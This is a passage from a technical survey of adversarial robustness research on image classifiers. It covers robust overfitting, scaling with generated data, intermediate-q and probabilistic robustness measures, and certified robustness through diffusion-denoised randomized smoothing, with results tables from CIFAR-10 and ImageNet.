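Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that during robust overfitting a network comes to rely less on features shared by several classes. Cars and trucks share wheels, for example, whereas a frog's eyes belong to one class. Wheels help the network rule out birds and ships, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. This hardly matters early in training. Once the loss is small, a one-hot label penalizes any remaining score for "truck", so the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels.

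To measure this, Wei and colleagues took each feature in the network's last layer and computed how much it adds to the score of the correct class. Averaging over attacked test images gives a list of contributions, A, for each class. They then compared the lists for every pair of classes i and j:

C[i, j] = cos( Aᵢ, Aⱼ )

A high value means that the network relies on the same features for both classes. The sum of the positive values rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had dropped considerably by the end of training. With distillation, there was no large difference between the best and last checkpoints, which fits the idea that a teacher's softer labels allow the network to use features that classes share.

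This account explains why soft labels help. It is also compatible with memorization, which Wei and colleagues include in their description of late training. Most of the evidence is still correlational, so the network could lose shared features as a by-product of whatever causes the decay.

Theory is further behind. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower limit on the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss, for models that predict a number and have squared error as their loss:

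gap ≥ σ² − ( √R + Lρ )²

σ² is the part of the labels that is noise, R is the error on clean training data, L limits how fast the model's output can change, and ρ is the size of the attack. If a smooth model fits its training data almost perfectly, R and Lρ are close to zero, so the gap must be at least about as large as the noise. This supports the idea that memorizing noisy labels is harmful. But for a fixed L, this lower bound gets weaker as attacks get larger, whereas experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues both found worse robust overfitting with larger attacks.

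### Generated images and the remaining gap

If memorization causes robust overfitting, the problem should shrink when a network rarely sees the same image twice. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers used image generators to make more, at first up to 50 million. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

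The record has changed little since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for this task. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Plain PGD training of a wide network reached 52.60% under AutoAttack in tests by Wu and colleagues, so the gain since 2020 is more than 22 points. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy, so even the most robust model is about six points less accurate on clean images.

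Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far scale could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the study's best model took a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and assumes today's training methods.

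The 90% ceiling may reflect the test more than the networks. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because about a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. On this estimate, the best model is about 15 points below human performance, although it is about 25 points below a perfect score.

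Newer scaling studies bear on this gap only indirectly because they cover different attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models of many sizes and finds that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by about 13 points. That average covers random noise, masks, and corrupted or restyled images, which are much easier to withstand than a PGD attack aimed at a specific network.

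Results for text look better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to bring the success rate of a strong attack on spam classifiers below 10%. The amount grew with model size to the power of 0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. As a share of that original computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. However, no model reached the target when training used a weaker attack that swaps in random word pieces.

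## Measuring robustness between average and worst case, and certifying it

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if an attack finds even one harmful change, however rare such changes are. Random noise seldom produces these rare changes, so accuracy under noise barely reflects them. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice and colleagues argue that the robustness people want probably lies between these extremes. They define a measure that covers the whole range from average to worst case and offer a practical way to estimate it.

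### A sliding scale

The measure averages the loss over many changes to one image, but first raises each loss to a power q:

measure(q) = ( average over δ of ℓ( f(x + δ), y )^q )^(1/q)

Here δ comes from a chosen distribution, such as one that makes every change within the l-infinity limit equally likely. At q = 1 the measure is the ordinary average loss. Larger values of q give more weight to high losses, and at q = infinity only the highest loss counts, which is what PGD tries to find. Rice and colleagues use the term intermediate-q robustness for values of q between 1 and infinity.

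Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the allowed changes and 10 on the other 1%. The measure is about 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100. The average (q = 1) is barely affected by the bad region, while the maximum is 10 however small that region is. At q = 10, the measure would fall from 6.3 to 2.5 if the region were ten thousand times smaller.

### Estimating the measure

The obvious method is to try random changes and average the results. In the example, 50 random samples miss the bad region about 60% of the time. When they do, the estimate is 0.1 at every q. The harmful regions around a real image can be far smaller than 1%.

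Rice and colleagues use path sampling, a technique from statistics and physics, which moves gradually from typical changes to harmful ones:

1. Start from a random change δ.
2. Raise a number t from 0 to q in equal steps.
3. At each step, move δ so that the chance of landing on any change is proportional to its loss to the power t, times its original probability.
4. Record the loss at the new δ.
5. Take the geometric mean of all the recorded losses.

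At t = 0 the samples are purely random. In the example, half of them fall in the bad region at t = 1, and 99% do at t = 2. With q = 10, about 90% of the samples along the whole path have a loss of 10, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The geometric mean of these losses is 6.3, which is the exact answer.

This works because, as t increases, the logarithm of the average of ℓ^t grows at a rate equal to the mean log loss of the samples at t. Integrating this rate from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the measure. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the last step needs no correction.

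The hard part is moving δ in the third step, for which Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It gives δ a random push, then uses the gradient to steer it towards higher loss. Any pixel value that reaches the limit is reflected back. PGD only moves δ towards higher loss, whereas this sampler should visit each region in proportion to its size and loss.

### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues compared three networks at ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Lower losses are better:

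| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| With PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The PGD-trained network has the highest average loss and by far the lowest worst-case loss. The network trained with random noise is the best of the three at q = 1 and q = 10, and the PGD-trained network is best from q = 100 onwards. Testing only the average and worst case would show that the ranking reverses, but not at which values of q.

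With the same number of steps, plain random sampling estimated the ordinary network's loss at q = 1,000 as 1.216, while path sampling estimated it as 4.991. Both estimates are far below the PGD loss. The most harmful changes may fill a tiny part of the allowed range, or 50 samples may be too few to reach them, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

The method also works without gradients. For small rotations, flips, crops and changes of scale, Rice and colleagues moved δ by a random walk. Training on random transformations lowered the loss at every q, from 0.444 to 0.186 at q = 1 (the average case) and from 4.889 to 1.711 at q = 1,000 (close to the worst case). The comparison did not include an adversarially trained network.

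Training on the measure is much harder than testing with it, because every update needs many samples. On MNIST, a network trained with path sampling at q = 1,000 had a PGD loss of 1.646, compared with 3.488 for one trained with random sampling and 0.270 for one trained with PGD. Rice and colleagues found the computation challenging on CIFAR-10, and they left open how best to estimate the measure during training.

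### Robustness to most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that the measure takes too much computation to use during training and that no clear rule connects a value of q to how a network will behave. They propose choosing a tolerance ρ instead, and counting an image as robust if the network labels it correctly under at least a share 1 − ρ of the allowed changes. If a loss of 10 means a wrong label, the image in the example counts as robust at ρ = 5% but not at ρ = 0.5%.

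To train for this, they minimize the average loss over the worst share ρ of the changes, a quantity that investors use to measure risk:

tail loss = min over α of [ α + average( max(ℓ − α, 0) ) / ρ ]

The program draws random changes, adjusts the cut-off α until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses exceeds it, and trains on those losses. At ρ = 5%, the tail loss in the example is 2.08.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with their new method correctly classified at least 99% of randomly changed versions of an image for 88.55% of test images. PGD training reached 82.32%, and training on the measure of Rice and colleagues reached 74.76%, below the 79.17% from ordinary training. The new method also kept clean accuracy at 93.82%, but accuracy against a PGD attack was only 0.71%.

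Robey and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain this pattern. For a simple problem with two classes, the accuracy lost by protecting against all but a fixed share of changes shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. The accuracy lost to worst-case robustness does not shrink this way. Protecting against most changes sacrifices little accuracy in high dimensions partly because nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the one direction that matters, so the classifier only has to withstand a small shift in that direction. With 3,072 input dimensions and ρ = 1%, that shift is only about 4% of ε.

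### Does it need its own training method?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets to compare methods for this kind of robustness. They conclude that adversarial training usually provides it "for free", while methods that train on random changes give almost no protection against strong attacks. A hybrid method, which trains on the PGD attack surrounded by the largest harmful region, came close to PGD training with 44.01% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but each epoch took more than five times as long. Their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 include these, with the last column calculated from the first and third:

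| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Robust to 99% of noise, among images classified correctly | Robust to 99% of noise, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Tail loss | 89.91% | about 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues leave out images that a network gets wrong even without noise, and suggest that including them, as Robey and colleagues' code does, is inconsistent. PGD training ranks first among these four if only correctly classified images count, and last if all images count. For an application with noise but no attacker, the last column is arguably more useful, and simple training with random noise does best there. Tail-loss training also took 61 seconds per epoch, twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and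 colleagues had presented it as needing considerably less computation.

All these figures depend on which noise the tester chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead search a flexible family of distributions for the most harmful one. On the CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary ResNet-18 classifies correctly without noise, its accuracy at 16/255 was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned distribution and zero under AutoAttack. If the search could use any distribution, it could put all its weight on the single worst change, and the measure would equal worst-case robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their measure as a complement to that of Rice and colleagues, which keeps the distribution fixed and varies the weight on high losses.

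Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) describe the newest training method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They generate adversarial examples and give the most extreme ones less weight. In their exact objective, these weights cancel the bias towards harmful changes, which leaves the average loss over Gaussian noise, or q = 1. They report consistent gains in robustness to random changes.

### From random noise to a guarantee

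Sampling cannot rule out a harmful change that no sample happened to hit. Randomized smoothing gets around this by changing how the classifier decides. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and answers with the majority label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than a certain l2 radius can alter that answer:

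R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With p = 0.9 it is 0.64, and with p = 0.5 it is zero.

Noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a small change to the image shifts the cloud slightly. The proof relies on the large overlap between the old and shifted clouds, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and the attacker pushes straight towards it. Moving the cloud by σ · Φ⁻¹(p) then reduces the majority to exactly half. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to models of any size.

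Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates a lower limit on p from a large sample. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ when the allowed chance of error is one in 1,000.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. This approach, called denoised smoothing, avoids retraining the classifier. But they had to train the denoiser specially, and the results were much worse than those of classifiers trained on noisy images.

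### Certificates from ready-made models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The first preprint listed Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and Kolter as authors. The version presented at ICLR 2023 added Rice and Mingjie Sun. It marks Carlini and Tramèr as joint first authors and does not describe individual contributions.

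Their method adds noise to an image, removes it with a single pass through the diffusion model, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times, counts the votes and computes the radius as before. The only adjustment is to tell the diffusion model how much noise to expect. During training, a diffusion model sees images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls as the noise increases. Dividing by √α leaves the original image plus noise with this variance:

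σ² = (1 − α) / α

The program finds the α that matches its own σ. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α is 0.8.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. This produces sharper images but can add details that change what the image shows. A single pass is much faster and gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues later found that a sampler without fresh noise does better than a single pass but needs 35 passes per image.

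Training on a wide range of noise levels explains much of the advantage over earlier denoisers. At σ = 0.5, a standard classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by a diffusion model trained on the full range.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. On ImageNet, the results were:

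| l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made models | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The method gains 14 points at radius 0.5, but it falls slightly behind from 1.5 and far behind at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues report a 7-point gap at 3.0, although their table shows 10. They suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong.

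On CIFAR-10, the ready-made models certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25 and 63.0% at 0.5. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 79.3% and 65.5%, ahead of all earlier methods. At radius 1.0, the fine-tuned model reached 35.5%, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier one. The early-stopped l2 network in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* had 71.6% robust accuracy under a PGD test at nearly the same radius as 0.5. Because PGD can miss failures, the fine-tuned model's certified accuracy at 0.5 is at most about six points below that network's true robust accuracy.

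### What "free" leaves out

The method doesn't require training a new model, but certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 100,000 noisy copies of it, and certifying one ImageNet image takes 10,000. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a fast graphics processor, one certificate takes about two minutes, and the full test set of 10,000 images takes two weeks. Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies.

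The ready-made classifiers were also trained on more data than the methods they beat. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about seven points less. Fine-tuning raised it to 63.8%, so extra data helps, but a little training can mostly make up for not having it.

The guarantees cover only very small changes. An ImageNet image at the size used here has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an l2 change of 0.5 evenly over them, each moves by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, the same radius covers shifts of about 2/255 in every value, well below the 8/255 standard for l-infinity attacks.

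### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work addresses the weak points of this method. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what the classifier receives after denoising:

denoised image = x + σ · ( true noise − predicted noise )

Any mistake in predicting the noise stays in the image, multiplied by σ. This fits the poor results at large radii, which require strong noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising, then train the classifier on it. They report the best certified accuracy so far for l2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though this training means the classifier is no longer off-the-shelf.

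Using the same σ for every image also lowers certified accuracy at some radii. In the ImageNet tests of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but certified no images at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 42.0% at radius 1.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses σ separately for each image. Because an attacker might alter the image to change that choice, the method smooths and certifies the choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

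This takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with earlier methods that vary the noise, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster. It treats the network as linear near each image and calculates how noise affects the output, which reduces the need for sampling. Its published results include l1 changes, where the limit is on the sum of all the pixel shifts. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 86.1% at an l1 radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method. At radius 3.0, the figures are 81.0% and 29.2%. These results can't be compared with the l2 results, because an l1 limit allows fewer changes than an l2 limit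 of the same size. The calculation also relies on an approximation of the network, which the original voting method doesn't need.
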